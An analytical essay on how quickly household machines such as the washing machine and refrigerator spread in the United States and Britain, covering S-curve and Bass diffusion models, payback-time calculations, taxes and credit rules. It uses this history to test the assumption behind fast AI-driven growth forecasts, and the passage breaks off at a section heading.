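# How fast household automation spread, and what that implies for AI forecasts

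## How the spread of household machines is measured

Household automation means machines that take over housework, such as washing machines, refrigerators, dishwashers and, more recently, robot vacuum cleaners and smart thermostats, which adjust the heating by themselves. American sales and ownership records for some of the older machines cover most of a century, long enough to trace how a machine went from rare to common.

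Many forecasts of rapid AI-driven growth assume that people adopt automation quickly once it pays for itself. If so, an AI system should start to change the economy within a few years of being able to do a job for less than a worker's wage. Records of how household machines spread could help test this assumption. The decision to buy a washing machine is fairly simple, because the household that pays for it also gets the time it saves. Many household machines have also finished spreading, so the whole course of their adoption is on record.

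This test is imperfect because households and firms adopt technology under different conditions. A firm that keeps an old technology can lose customers to its competitors, while a family that keeps washing by hand faces no such threat. In *Forecasting the Decline of Superseded Technologies*, MacRae (2018) describes a school of economists who think firms adopt more because of this threat than in the hope of extra profit. That would make firms faster to adopt than households. But MacRae also argues that a firm's technology is often so entangled with the rest of its operations that it is harder to replace than an individual buyer's, which would make firms slower.

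### Penetration and the S-curve

Diffusion is the spread of a technology through a population over time. Peres, Muller and Mahajan (2010), in *Innovation diffusion and new product growth models*, prefer a narrower definition in which social influence must drive the spread. Scholars disagree about whether it does, so the broad definition is safer. The usual measure for household machines is household penetration, the share of households that own the machine. Penetration tends to follow an S-curve over time, rising slowly at first, then quickly, then levelling off. The level at which it flattens is called the ceiling, which can be well below 100% because some homes have no room for the machine or no use for it.

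Forecasters use such curves to get a base rate, which is how often or how fast something happened in comparable past cases. Those cases are the reference class. If the typical appliance on a list took thirty years to spread, the list is the reference class and thirty years is the base rate. Removing the kitchen machines may well change the base rate, which is why so much of the argument is about what belongs on the list.

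The simplest formula for an S-curve is the logistic:

P(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t0)))

P(t) is penetration in year t, K is the ceiling, t0 is the year in which penetration reaches half the ceiling, and r sets the speed. P reaches 10% of K when e^(−r(t − t0)) equals 9, which happens ln(9)/r years before t0. It reaches 90% of K the same number of years after t0. The main part of the climb, from 10% to 90% of the ceiling, therefore takes 2·ln(9)/r years, or about 4.39/r.

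Tech Brew's *Tech Adoption Rates Keep Getting Steeper* (2019), a trade-press item, reports that the stove took roughly 54 years to spread from about 10% to 90% of American households, and colour television roughly 19. Solving the rule for r gives about 0.08 for the stove and 0.23 for the television.

The newsletter's percentages are of all households, while the formula uses percentages of the ceiling. A machine that levels off at 75% of homes never reaches 90% of them, so it would look very slow on the newsletter's measure even if it reached its own ceiling in fifteen years. Early in the process, nobody knows the ceiling. Well before t0, the logistic is almost exactly K·e^(r(t − t0)), a plain exponential, so a high ceiling with a late midpoint fits the early data just as well as a low ceiling with an early one.

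The choice of 10% and 90% is only a convention. *The ‘b’s’ Knees* (Levinson, 2026) shows that several rules for dating the fast phase of a logistic curve differ only in the percentages they use. One rule starts and ends the phase where the curve's third derivative is zero, which is at 21% and 79%. For the same curve with r at 0.2, this rule gives a fast phase of 13 years, while the usual window gives 22.

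The logistic curve also makes the assumption under test precise. Narayanan and Pace (2025), in *Can the Nexus of Scaling Laws Coupled with Constant or Variable Elasticity*, model buyers who choose between an old product and a new one whose relative price falls by a steady percentage every year. The new product's share of purchases then follows a logistic curve with r = σm, where m is the rate at which the relative price falls and σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how readily buyers switch in response. If the relative price falls by 10% a year (m ≈ 0.105), the new product's share takes about 21 years to rise from 10% to 90% when σ is 2, and about eight years when σ is 5.

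Narayanan and Pace attribute low values of σ partly to adoption friction, meaning anything other than price and performance that delays a worthwhile purchase, such as existing contracts or the effort of finding out about the product. They apply the same reasoning to AI and human labour, but their model has no lag. Buyers respond at once to the current year's price, so if the price stopped falling, the share would stop rising. The share therefore rises slowly in the model only if prices fall slowly or buyers are reluctant to substitute, not because people take years to make a worthwhile purchase. Appliance purchases can help show whether households do take years.

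### The Bass model

Marketing scholars mostly use a different formula, which Bass (1969), in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables*, introduced and tested on eleven products. Take the people who will eventually buy the machine, and let F be the fraction who already have. For someone who has not yet bought, the chance of buying in the next short interval is

p + qF

per unit of time. Lilien, Rangaswamy and De Bruyn, in *The Bass Model*, explain p, the coefficient of innovation, as a constant tendency to buy regardless of what anyone else has done. Advertising works through p. The coefficient of imitation, q, multiplies the fraction of buyers so far and stands for word of mouth. If q is larger than p, yearly sales rise to a peak and then fall, and cumulative ownership makes an S. If p is larger, sales are highest at launch and decline from there, as with a blockbuster film.

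Kohli, Lehmann and Pae (1999), in *Extent and Impact of Incubation Time in New Product Diffusion*, estimated both numbers for 32 consumer durables and found averages of 0.0076 for p and 0.276 for q. With those values, a potential buyer has less than a 1% chance of buying in the first year. Once half the eventual owners have the machine, the yearly rate is close to 15%. Penetration goes from 10% to 90% of the ceiling in a little under 15 years. (When p is tiny beside q, the Bass curve is very nearly a logistic with r = p + q, so the 4.39/r rule still roughly works.)

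These averages are not very stable. Kohli and colleagues cite an earlier survey of 213 applications of the model with a mean p of 0.03, four times theirs. The model also forecasts poorly from early data. When they fitted it to the first four, six or eight years of sales and predicted penetration one to three years ahead, the average error was 34%. Adding information about similar products, including the time between each one's invention and launch, reduced the error to 26%.

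A good fit also does not show that buyers are imitating each other. Peres and colleagues describe a rival school of models in which buyers act independently. They differ in income and in how much they want the product, and each buys once the price falls below what they are willing to pay. If incomes have the usual skewed distribution, with many modest earners and a long tail of rich ones, this also produces an S-curve. If word of mouth set the pace for appliances, today's faster communication should speed up the adoption of AI, but it should matter much less if price and income set the pace.

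### Whether a machine pays for itself

The assumption concerns automation that pays for itself, so it needs a measure of that too. Payback time is the purchase price divided by the yearly net saving:

payback time = C / (S + wH)

C is the price, S is the yearly cash saving after running costs, H is the hours saved per year after subtracting supervision time, and w is the value of an hour. Supervision time is the time a person spends preparing, tending or correcting the machine.

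Suppose a hypothetical machine costs $500 and saves $20 a year in cash. It takes over a chore that requires 90 hours a year but needs 30 hours of loading, emptying and fixing, so H, the net hours saved per year, is 60. A clumsier version needs 80 hours of attention, so its H is only 10.

| Value of an hour | Payback, 60 hours saved | Payback, 10 hours saved |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 25 years | 25 years |
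| $2 | 3.6 years | 12.5 years |
| $10 | 10 months | 4.2 years |
| $20 | 5 months | 2.3 years |

The same machine can be a terrible purchase or an excellent one, depending on how much the time it saves is worth. That value has no market record because housework is unpaid, and a saved hour brings in money only if someone can spend it on paid work.

Slow adoption counts against the assumption only if the machine was worth buying for the households that held back, and ownership statistics don't measure w, what an hour was worth to them. Inferring w from the purchases themselves would be circular, since every machine would then be worth buying for exactly the people who bought it. The going wage for domestic help is a better estimate because it comes from outside the data, though it may overstate what an hour was worth to someone who had no paid work to do instead.

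### Year zero

How long a machine took to spread depends on the starting date chosen. At least three are defensible: the invention, the first sale, and the first version that an ordinary household could usefully own. Kohli and colleagues measured the gap between invention and launch. They deliberately dated invention late, by the last patent before launch, and dated launch by the start of substantial sales. The gap averaged 8.3 years and ranged from zero for the electric carving knife to 23 years for the dishwasher.

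Even with similar definitions, scholars disagree about the dates. Bayus, Kang and Agarwal (2007), in *Creating Growth in New Markets*, give an introductory period for each of 30 products, running from commercialisation through the years of very low sales. Six household machines appear in both studies under comparable names:

| Machine | Invention (Kohli and colleagues) | Launch (Kohli and colleagues) | Introductory period (Bayus and colleagues) |
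|---|---|---|---|
| Dishwasher | 1889 | 1912 | 1915–1944 |
| Clothes washer | 1906 | 1910 | 1921–1932 |
| Vacuum cleaner | 1907 | 1908 | 1911–1933 |
| Home freezer | 1924 | 1929 | 1946–1949 |
| Clothes dryer | 1930 | 1939 | 1935–1949 |
| Microwave oven | 1945 | 1955 | 1970–1975 |

The microwave took 25 years longer to spread if the count starts at its invention rather than at the commercialisation date given by Bayus and colleagues. But their commercialisation date for the dryer is four years earlier than the launch date given by Kohli and colleagues.

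*The Market Evolution and Sales Takeoff of Product Innovations* (Agarwal and Bayus, 2002) argues that sales start low because the first commercial versions are primitive, which is a reason to measure adoption from the first usable version. If so, part of what looks like slow adoption is time spent improving the machines, and buyers who waited were behaving sensibly. But deciding which version was first usable takes judgement, and it is tempting to decide by looking at when sales rose.

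Many published curves skip the early years. Golder and Tellis (1997), in *Will It Ever Fly?*, studied the sudden jump in sales that most successful durables go through, and noted that diffusion researchers often use data only from that jump onward. The jump came an average of 18 years after introduction for products from before the Second World War and six years for later ones. Penetration at the jump averaged only 1.7% for the post-war products.

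The choice of starting point also affects whether adoption appears to be speeding up, as people often suppose. In the data of Kohli and colleagues, later products reached peak sales sooner after launch (a correlation of −0.61 with launch year), but the time between invention and launch did not shrink (0.02). The faster rise to peak sales may be partly an artefact, because four of the newest products had not yet peaked when the data ended in 1992. The calculation therefore leaves them out and includes only the recent products that peaked quickly.

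### Owners, users and missing failures

Ownership figures don't show how much households use a machine, and long historical series rarely measure this intensity of use. MacRae discusses the standard definition of adoption, from the sociologist Everett Rogers, which requires "full use" of an innovation. By that definition, few households have adopted the microwave oven, because most that have one also keep a conventional oven. MacRae uses a weaker test, which requires people to use the technology for most of the tasks it was designed for.

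Some surveys also measure how often households use a machine. Preliminary figures in the US Energy Information Administration's *Appliances in U.S. homes, by home size, 2024* (2026) show that only about 5% of homes do not use a microwave, while about a quarter use one fifteen or more times a week. A penetration figure counts those frequent users the same as homes that use a microwave once a week. This matters a good deal for AI growth forecasts, because the gain depends on how much work people do with AI rather than how many subscribe.

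Adoption data can also leave out machines that failed to sell. Kohli and colleagues studied only successful products, partly because data on failures are hard to get. According to *What Causes Markets To Take Off?* in MIT Sloan Management Review, all 30 innovations that Agarwal and Bayus studied led to successful new markets. Lilien and colleagues warn that forecasts built on such data have a "success bias", because the data show how successful products spread but not how likely a new product is to succeed. MacRae adds that the S-curve may look universal only because of which cases people chose to record, though there is little evidence either way.

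How much this distorts a test of the assumption depends on why the missing machines failed. Leaving out machines that were bad value does no harm, because the assumption only covers automation that pays for itself. But a machine that would have paid for itself and that households still ignored would be a clear counterexample, and the lists would leave it out too. Base rates from these lists are therefore probably too fast, and the lists can't be used to estimate by how much.

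### The American household series

The most convenient source for long comparisons is Our World in Data's *Share of United States households using specific technologies*, a free online compilation that runs from 1860 to 2019. The data is credited to the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn, but it comes from well over a dozen sources, including histories of consumption by Stanley Lebergott, a 1994 article by Sue Bowden and Avner Offer on appliances and the use of time, and an earlier collection by the analyst Horace Dediu. For dishwashers, dryers, freezers, microwaves, refrigerators and washers, the compilers used figures from *Engines of Liberation*, a 2005 paper by the economist Jeremy Greenwood and colleagues, and switched to Census Bureau data for 1992 to 2011. A kink in one of those curves around 1992 may therefore reflect the change of source rather than a change in how many households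 had the machine.

Our World in Data's *Technology Diffusion (Comin and Hobijn (2004) and others)*, the technical record behind the chart, lists 45 series that do not all measure the same thing. Most count households, but the smartphone series counts adults, the podcast series counts anyone aged 12 or over who has ever listened to one, and the power-steering series is a percentage of cars produced. The dataset also includes container ports and boiler pollution controls. Washing machines appear twice, as "Washer" and as "Washing machine", and refrigerators also appear twice, so two people can quote different figures for the same machine in the same year and both cite the same dataset.

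For the six appliances with Census data, the stated sources stop at 2011. EIA's household survey is much more recent, and for major appliances such as the dishwasher it covers both ownership and use. But its microwave figures count homes that use one, so they cannot simply be added to an ownership curve. The compilation has no series for robot vacuums or smart thermostats, the two household machines most like AI in that they run without a person operating them.

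## The washing machine in the United States and Britain

Electric washing machines appeared around 1908. By 1925, 24% of American homes with electricity had one, and by 1940 a little over 60% did. Scott (2020), in *“Forced selling”, domesticity, and the diffusion of washing-machines in inter-war America*, considers this slow. The electric refrigerator, a newer machine that cost more than twice as much, was in only 1% of those homes in 1925 but had overtaken the washer by 1940. Washers should have found buyers easily, because American housewives disliked laundry more than any other chore, and those who could afford to pay someone else to do it usually did. A week's wash by hand meant carrying and heating about fifty gallons of water, then rubbing, rinsing and wringing every piece.

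Scott also finds no takeoff in the washer's sales. Ownership rose from 24% in 1925 to 60% in 1940, about 2.4 percentage points a year, without the acceleration that an S-curve would normally show. But Scott's series starts in 1922, some fourteen years after the first electric washers. By then ownership had probably long passed 1.7%, the penetration at which the average post-war product took off in Golder and Tellis's data, so any early jump in sales would have come before the series begins. The middle of a logistic curve is also nearly straight, and if the ceiling was about 80%, ownership rose from 30% to 75% of that ceiling between 1925 and 1940.

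These percentages are shares of homes with electricity. Only about 40% of American homes had electricity in 1922, and farms were far behind towns. The share of all homes with an electric washer was therefore much lower at first, and then grew faster than these percentages did. The percentages also leave out the gasoline-powered washers that many farm families bought.

### Laundries and salesmen

In the towns, the washing machine's main rival was the commercial laundry, which collected a family's dirty clothes and returned them damp, dry or ironed, depending on the price. Scott cites an estimate that this cost the average family $80 a year. Laundries took in $700 million from households in 1928, which implies about nine million customer families. At the start of 1929, about 5.7 million homes had electric washers.

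The figure of nine million families may be far too high. The $700 million comes from an appliance trade magazine. Scott's own table of laundry receipts, taken from a history of the laundry industry, totals only $526 million for 1929, including work for commercial customers. Households provided about 60% of the laundries' business in 1939. If their share was the same in 1929, families spent about $316 million, enough for about four million families at $80 each. In that case, more homes had an electric washer than used a commercial laundry.

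Laundries mainly served white-collar workers in large cities. Blue-collar families mostly washed by hand, and door-to-door washing machine salesmen concentrated on them. In 1927 the sales manager of Easy, one of the leading makers, said that 70–75% of its sales came directly from house-to-house selling. Maytag, the market leader, supervised about 6,800 door-to-door salesmen that year. They offered to do a family's wash free in its own home, and pressed for a sale only afterwards. By the company's formula, six demonstrations led to three machines left on trial and one sale. Most buyers paid in instalments. About 75% of Maytag's customers did so in the 1920s, and the vice-president of Hurley, another maker, put its share at 95%.

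These sales are some evidence of adoption friction. Many of the buyers could have gone to a shop, but they bought only after a salesman had washed their clothes in front of them. If the machine was worth its price to them, something else had held them back, perhaps doubt that it would get clothes clean. But some buyers may have made a bad purchase. Even the trade called its method "forced selling", and Scott says the salesmen often exaggerated what the machine could do.

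Door-to-door selling overcame households' reluctance to buy a washing machine, but it also gave them more reason to hesitate by raising the price. Salesmen typically took 10–15% of the list price, plus bonuses, and dealers needed wide margins to cover their other costs. In 1937 an executive at the retailer Sears said the company could sell an own-brand washer for $89.50 that was equivalent to a $155 machine from a manufacturer's brand, mainly by cutting the retail margin. If both machines saved a household the same amount each year, the more expensive one would take 73% longer to pay for itself.

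Prices fell sharply in the Depression. Dividing the sales revenue in Scott's table by the number of machines gives the average price:

| Year | Washers sold | Average price | Laundry receipts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1925 | 726,000 | $143 | $360 million |
| 1929 | 956,000 | $113 | $526 million |
| 1931 | 812,000 | $85 | $445 million |
| 1933 | 967,000 | $62 | $279 million |
| 1935 | 1,229,000 | $65 | $343 million |
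| 1940 | 1,553,000 | $73 | $432 million |

Americans bought slightly more washers in 1933 than in 1929, even though many had lost their jobs in between. Many blue-collar families could no longer afford a washer, but white-collar families began to buy them to save on the laundry bill. These new buyers shopped around for a low price and had little patience with salesmen.

### The work a wringer machine left

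Washers in this period still needed a person beside them. *The “One Best Way” to Wash* (Frederick, 1922), an extract from a pamphlet that Hurley sponsored, gives a routine of fifteen steps. The housewife sorted and soaked the clothes, heated the water and ran the first load for about 15 minutes. While it ran, she wrung out the clothes still soaking, filled the rinse tubs and prepared bluing, a dye that makes white fabric look whiter. She then fed the washed clothes through the wringer, a pair of rollers that squeezes out water, and rinsed them. Two more loads of whites followed, then the flannels, the coloured clothes and perhaps a separate load of stockings.

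A motor turned the rollers, but the user had to feed in each piece by hand between the stages of the wash, so she had to supervise the machine for nearly as long as the wash lasted. Scott concludes that the machine removed most of the heavy labour but a much smaller share of the time.

There is little good evidence on how many hours laundry took. *Engines of Liberation* (Greenwood, Seshadri and Yorukoglu, 2005) cites a study of twelve American farm wives from 1945–46. One of them, a Mrs Verett, took about four hours to wash 38 pounds of laundry before her home had electrical equipment, and 41 minutes afterwards. She already had a gas-powered washer, and with electricity she got a new washer, a dryer and a water heater all at once, so the difference does not measure the gain from replacing a washboard with a machine. *Engines of Liberation* describes her first method as washing by hand and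 mentions the gas-powered washer in a footnote. *The Household Equipment Revolution* (Adamopoulou, Greenwood and Guner, 2024) states more openly that she had one.

The comparison therefore cannot show how much time a washing machine saved over a washboard. The four-hour figure is a rough guide to how long a large wash took with a machine but no hot water supply, though it comes from one woman on one farm.

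### Did the washer pay for itself?

Easy sold one of its models for $99.50 until September 1930. Suppose a family that spent the average $80 a year on laundry had bought one. Frederick put the electricity for a week's washing at 4 cents and the soap, starch and fuel at 15 cents, or about $10 a year altogether. That leaves a cash saving of $70:

payback time = 99.50 / 70 ≈ 1.4 years

In cash alone, the machine paid for itself in about 17 months. Repairs and instalment charges would have added a few more.

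But the housewife now had to do work that the laundry used to do, so the hours saved, H, are negative. The number of hours added depends on the service she gave up. A family whose clothes had come back damp was already drying and ironing them at home, so a machine might have added only two hours a week. Replacing a fuller service might have added four or six. The upper end of the table values an hour at 37.5 cents, based on the $3 a day that Frederick gives as a laundress's wage and an eight-hour day.

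| Value of an hour | 2 extra hours a week | 4 extra hours a week | 6 extra hours a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.4 years | 1.4 years | 1.4 years |
| 10 cents | 1.7 years | 2.0 years | 2.6 years |
| 20 cents | 2.0 years | 3.5 years | 13 years |
| 30 cents | 2.6 years | 13 years | Never |
| 37.5 cents | 3.2 years | Never | Never |

Four extra hours a week of the housewife's time, valued at a laundress's wage, came to $78 a year, while the cash saving was only $70. Cutting the price of the machine would not have helped, because the family lost money every year it used it. By January 1933 makers had brought their cheapest models down to $30–40, which would make the washer a bargain in most of the table's cases but not in those marked "Never". A 1940 article in an appliance trade magazine estimated that about a quarter of the women who sent their washing out would not do it themselves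 even with a machine, and said such a woman "wouldn't have a washing machine as a gift".

The lower values in the table may be more realistic for a woman with no paid work to go to. At 10 cents an hour, the machine paid for itself within about two and a half years in every column. So even at the same price and with the same laundry bill, it was probably a good purchase for many laundry customers and a bad one for many others. The Depression would have made it a good purchase for more families, because they had less money and less chance of using the time to earn any.

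The calculation also depends on what the $80 bought. Frederick paid a laundry $5.80 to wash and dry one week's clothes for a family of four, without ironing, which is about $300 a year. A family paying that much would have recovered the price of the washer in under six months, even counting four hours a week at the laundress's wage. Most families spent far less, so they probably sent out only part of their washing or chose a cheaper service.

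Frederick's own comparison does not count the cost of the housewife's time. She estimates that a week's washing and ironing for four people costs $11.80 at a laundry, $4.63 with a laundress and 84 cents with Hurley's washer and ironing machine. If the work took the housewife a full day with the machines, and her day was worth the same $3 as the laundress's, the 84 cents would become $3.84. The saving over the laundress would shrink from $3.79 a week to 79 cents. Scott points out that Frederick also leaves out depreciation and repairs. Those could easily use up the remaining saving.

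For a family that washed by hand, the machine saved no cash and added about $2 a year for electricity. If it saved two hours a week, a $99.50 washer took 5.3 years to pay for itself when an hour of the family's time was valued at 20 cents, and 2.7 years at 37.5 cents. These estimates are probably too pessimistic, because the formula counts only hours, and an hour of feeding clothes into a wringer was much less tiring than an hour at a washboard. Scott regards that relief as the machine's main benefit. Blue-collar families bought it for that reason, mostly on credit.

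Payback time also leaves out the risk of buying on installments. A family could cancel the laundry when money was short, but if it fell behind on payments for a washer, it could lose the machine and everything it had already paid. A cautious family might therefore have kept using the laundry even if the washer looked cheaper.

### The automatic

The automatic washing machine filled, washed, rinsed and spun by itself, so the housewife could load it and leave. Two young inventors developed one in 1935 but had to go outside the washing machine industry for backing. Bendix, an aviation company, backed them and put an automatic on sale in 1937. The first automatics were very expensive. They became affordable in the 1950s, the decade in which, according to Scott, home washers won out over commercial laundries.

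The table above shows why the laundry's remaining customers might switch to an automatic. If the machine cut the weekly work from four hours to the 41 minutes of Mrs Verett's second wash, the remaining time would cost about $13 a year at 37.5 cents an hour, leaving a net saving of $57. A family that would never have recovered the price of a wringer machine could then recover a $200 outlay in three and a half years. This overstates the automatic's benefit, because Mrs Verett also had a dryer and a water heater. But the 1920s wage is much too low for the 1950s, so the calculation also undervalues the hours saved.

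Washers already had a large market before the automatic caught on. More than half of wired homes had one by 1940, and a 1947 survey found them in 61% of urban families, when almost all the machines in use were still wringers. The historian Parr describes how Canadian makers forecast a breakthrough for automatics every year in the 1950s, while wringer machines kept selling well. An executive at one maker there called this strange, because Canadian buyers usually followed American trends more closely. Many households, then, were willing to buy a machine that needed constant attention, and some kept buying it when they had an alternative. The automatic mattered most to people whose time was valuable or who could pay someone else to do the washing.

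The automatic washer also made coin-operated launderettes possible, so people without the money or space for a washer could still use one. Ownership figures count these people as non-adopters even if a machine did all their washing.

### Space, wages and patents

American washer ownership in the 1930s varied a great deal from place to place, and much less with income. Government figures for 1935–36 show that among New England families with incomes of $3,000–3,500, 8% had a powered washer in the largest cities, 37% in other large cities, 54% in medium-sized ones and 64% in small ones. A wringer machine needed rinse tubs beside it, which could triple the space it took up, and homes in small cities were more likely to have a basement or a big kitchen. But large cities also had more laundries, so lack of space is probably not the whole explanation.

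In the South the obstacle was cheap labour. Black women had few other ways to earn a living, so they did laundry for wages that even most working-class white families could afford. A washing machine therefore replaced only a small bill, which made S in the payback formula small. Among families with the same incomes as in the New England comparison, only 12% in large Southern cities and 14% in medium-sized ones had a washer. Maytag closed its Atlanta branch in 1930, five years after opening it. By 1947, 36% of urban families in the South had a machine, compared with 76% in the Midwest.

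Scott gives at least as much weight to a custom surviving from slavery, under which washing clothes was considered beneath a white woman's dignity. Some salesmen tried to overcome this by appealing to racial prejudice, telling white customers that it was unsanitary to have a Black laundress wash their clothes. Custom and price are hard to separate here, since low wages kept the custom affordable. The region had no general aversion to appliances. In its large cities, vacuum cleaner ownership rose with income, from 8% of families with incomes of $750–1,000 to 83% of those with $5,000–7,500.

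Manufacturers were partly to blame for the wringer washer's long survival. From 1917 Maytag controlled the syndicates that held the basic patents, including the one on the swinging wringer, and its licensees accounted for 85% of the powered washers sold in 1922. Maytag used the patents to collect royalties and, for a time, to fix prices. The royalties were only about 50 cents a machine, so they cannot have affected sales much. The lack of competition over design probably did more harm. Maytag introduced a successful model in 1922 and made much the same machine until the Second World War. It launched an automatic in 1949, twelve years after Bendix did.

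Maytag's claim to the patents was weak from the start, but the company kept winning in court until a case that reached the Supreme Court in 1939. Scott believes a more inventive industry could have produced the automatic washer earlier. That is plausible, but the makers of the 1920s might also have failed to build one that ordinary families could afford.

Laundries also advertised to compete with the washing machine. In 1925 their trade association started a four-year campaign with a budget of $4 million, which it raised to $6 million the next year. In the mid-1930s, sales of gasoline washers grew much faster than sales of electric ones. The gasoline machines were bought by farm families, few of whom had a laundry nearby, so Scott takes the faster growth as evidence that laundries were holding back sales in the towns. Farm families could also have been catching up after several very bad years.

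### Britain and the vacuum cleaner comparison

British households were much slower still. Scott and Pavlisa (2025), in *Labor-saving durables, women’s labor-force participation, and government macroeconomic policy*, compare ten countries in 1959. The figures are percentages of households, and income is GDP per head in 1960, in 1990 international dollars:

| Country | Washing machine | Vacuum cleaner | Income |
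|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | 55 | 80 | 11,707 |
| United States | 93 | 73 | 11,193 |
| England and Wales | 29.3 | 70.5 | 8,571 (UK) |
| Australia | 39 | 71 | 8,539 |
| Denmark | 9 | 69 | 8,477 |
| France | 19 | 22 | 7,049 |
| Belgium | 55 | 20 | 6,779 |
| Finland | 25 | 14 | 6,051 |
| Italy | 5 | No figure | 5,531 |
| Japan | 17 | 2 | 3,879 |

In England and Wales, 29% of households had a washing machine, against 93% in the United States, but vacuum cleaners were almost equally common in both places. Scott and Pavlisa conclude that the British had no objection to labour-saving appliances as such. Vacuum cleaners were much cheaper than washing machines and needed no plumbing and little space, so comparing their ownership is a fair test of attitudes but not of what people could afford.

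The 1959 figure of 93% for the United States looks too high. Adamopoulou and colleagues put American washing machine ownership at 82% in 2005, and ownership is unlikely to have fallen by eleven points over 46 years in which the country became far richer. The 93% comes from trade sources, which probably estimated ownership from sales or counted only homes with electricity. The gap with Britain was certainly large, but perhaps a little less than 64 points.

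Scott and Pavlisa also say that Britain was far behind countries with similar incomes. For washing machines, the table supports this only in part. Australia and Belgium were ahead of Britain, but France was behind, and so was Denmark, where blocks of flats usually had a communal laundry. Belgium had nearly twice Britain's ownership rate with about four fifths of its income, so income alone evidently did not determine how many households had a washer.

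### Purchase tax and deposits

For most of the 1950s the British government was deliberately discouraging people from buying appliances. The pound had a fixed exchange rate, and when it came under pressure, ministers tried to reduce spending at home. One of their tools was purchase tax, a tax on the wholesale price of goods. On washing machines it was 50% or more from April 1951 until April 1958:

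| From | Tax on the wholesale price |
|---|---|
| April 1951 | about 66% |
| April 1953 | 50% |
| October 1955 | 60% |
| April 1958 | 30% |
| April 1959 | 25% |

Scott and Pavlisa compare this with taxes abroad using a 1957 Ford Motor Company memorandum. According to the memorandum, Britain's 60% purchase tax on cars was roughly equal to a 50% retail sales tax, when the rates were 24% in France, 7% in Italy and 6% in Germany. If the same was true of washing machines, the tax raised the price, and therefore the payback time, by half, so a machine that would have paid for itself in four years without the tax took six.

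The British government also regulated credit, often requiring a deposit of at least 50%. In 1959 a semi-automatic washing machine cost about £120, or nine weeks' wages for the average male manual worker, who earned £13.20 a week. A 50% deposit was four and a half weeks' wages. In 1922 American buyers could get one of Hurley's washers for $10 down and twelve monthly payments. A deposit rule does not change payback time, but it can stop a family from buying a machine that would pay for itself within a year or two. The British rule was a clear case of adoption friction that the government created on purpose.

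American officials who collected figures on appliances in 1959 blamed Britain's taxes and credit rules for its low sales. The timing of sales gives this explanation some support. An earlier study that Scott and Pavlisa cite counted 18 changes to the tax or the credit rules between June 1951 and September 1965, and found that these changes made monthly sales of washing machines and televisions extremely volatile. But a family that expects a tax cut next spring will wait for it, so tax changes can cause big monthly swings in sales without much affecting how many families own a machine ten years later.

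Adoption in Britain was also slower because many kitchens were too small for both a washer and a refrigerator, and because from the 1960s onwards there was often a launderette nearby. Scott and Pavlisa date the arrival of automatic washing machines in Britain to the 1960s, although they quote a 1959 price of £174 for one. Purchase tax was 25–36% for the fifteen years before value added tax replaced it in 1973, when ownership of washing machines was still far from universal.

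### Whose income bought the machine

Scott and Pavlisa also used a British household survey from 1953 to see which families bought a washing machine. About 10% of the people surveyed had one. Family income mattered most. A family with 10% more income was about 0.7 percentage points more likely to own a washer, after allowing for age, family size, housing and region.

The chance of owning a washer or refrigerator rose about twice as much with a wife's earnings as with her husband's. An extra £100 a year earned by the wife went with a chance of owning a washer that was 1.9 percentage points higher, compared with 0.8 points for an extra £100 earned by the husband. For refrigerators, the figures were 1.3 and 0.6 points.

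The order reverses when earnings are compared by standard deviation. A husband who earned one standard deviation above the mean was 2.6 percentage points more likely to have a washer at home, compared with 1.4 points for a wife. The two results can both be true because husbands' earnings varied far more between families, with an implied standard deviation of roughly £300, compared with £75 for wives.

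Scott and Pavlisa favor the explanation that a wife's earnings measure the time she has taken away from housework. This fits the payback formula, in which a machine is worth more when an hour is worth more. A rival theory is that a wife who earns a larger share of the family's money has more say in how the family spends it. Scott and Pavlisa tested this with the ratio of the wife's earnings to the husband's and found no significant link with owning either machine, though missing answers reduced their sample.

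The "twice as much" figure is uncertain. The estimates are 1.9 points for the wife, with a standard error of 0.7, and 0.8 points for the husband, with a standard error of 0.2. If the two errors are independent, the difference between the estimates is about one and a half times its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. The evidence for a difference is even weaker for refrigerators.

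Even a precise estimate would not show that wives' earnings led families to buy washing machines, because the machine may have come first and allowed the wife to take a job. Greenwood and colleagues argue for something close to this. In their model of the American economy, married women's employment rises by 51 percentage points, and better household technology alone accounts for 28 of them. The same correlation would appear if some couples cared more about the wife's career and less about doing housework the old way. Because the survey questioned each family only once, its data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

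The later British surveys are much larger, covering about 91,000 households between 1969 and 1981, but they have the same weakness. Households with a working wife were 4.6 percentage points more likely to have a washing machine. Among those households, ownership rose with the wife's hourly pay but barely varied with the number of hours she worked, as one would expect if families weighed the price of a machine against the value of her time. But well-paid wives probably also had better-paid husbands and larger kitchens, and the statistical controls may not fully account for those differences.

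Scott and Pavlisa counted a household as having access to a laundry or launderette if it spent any money on laundry during a two-week diary. Households with access by this measure were 26 percentage points less likely to own a washer, one of the largest figures in the study. The figure should not be read as the effect of living near a launderette, because families without a machine are more likely to pay for laundry even if everyone on their street lives the same distance from one.

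It is also hard to tell how much the tax cuts of the 1970s contributed to the faster spread of appliances in that decade. Equal pay legislation came into force between 1970 and 1975, more married women took jobs, and families had fewer children. All of these could have made a washing machine a better purchase. The British figures for the 1950s are easier to interpret, at least when testing the assumption that people quickly adopt automation that pays for itself. The tax pushed up the price and buyers had to put down a month's wages as a deposit, so a family that kept washing by hand was not necessarily passing up a good investment.

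## The refrigerator, the television and the microwave oven

In 1920, 8% of American families had a washing machine and 1% had a mechanical refrigerator, according to econlife's *Technology and the Gender Gap* (2014), a blog post. By 1940 the refrigerator had overtaken the washer, even though it cost more than twice as much. Scott's refrigerator figures for homes with electricity, 1% in 1925 and more than 60% in 1940, fit a logistic curve that rises from 10% to 90% in about 13 years, if the ceiling is 100%. The washer's figures for the same homes and years give about 34 years, even if its ceiling was only 80%. These estimates are rough because each uses only two points, but the gap between them is too large to be explained by the method.

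Many homes had no electricity, so the share of all homes with a refrigerator was lower than the share of electrified homes with one. *Living Standards in U.S* (1951), an article on census results in the New Zealand newspaper the Press, puts mechanical refrigerators in four out of ten American homes in 1940 and eight out of ten in 1950. The Henry Ford museum's catalogue entry *General Electric "Monitor-Top" Refrigerator, circa 1934* gives the share of households with one as 10% in 1930 and 56% in 1940. The two 1940 figures would agree if the museum's figure covers only homes with electricity and a little over 70% of homes had it.

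Electricity also explains most of the difference in refrigerator ownership between town and country. In 1950, according to the Census Bureau's *Heating Equipment and Type of Heating and Cooking Fuel*, 86% of urban homes and 63% of farm homes had a mechanical refrigerator. But 22% of farm homes had no electric light, compared with 1% of urban homes. If none of those homes had a refrigerator, ownership among homes with electric light was about 87% in towns and 81% on farms.

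### Why the refrigerator spread quickly

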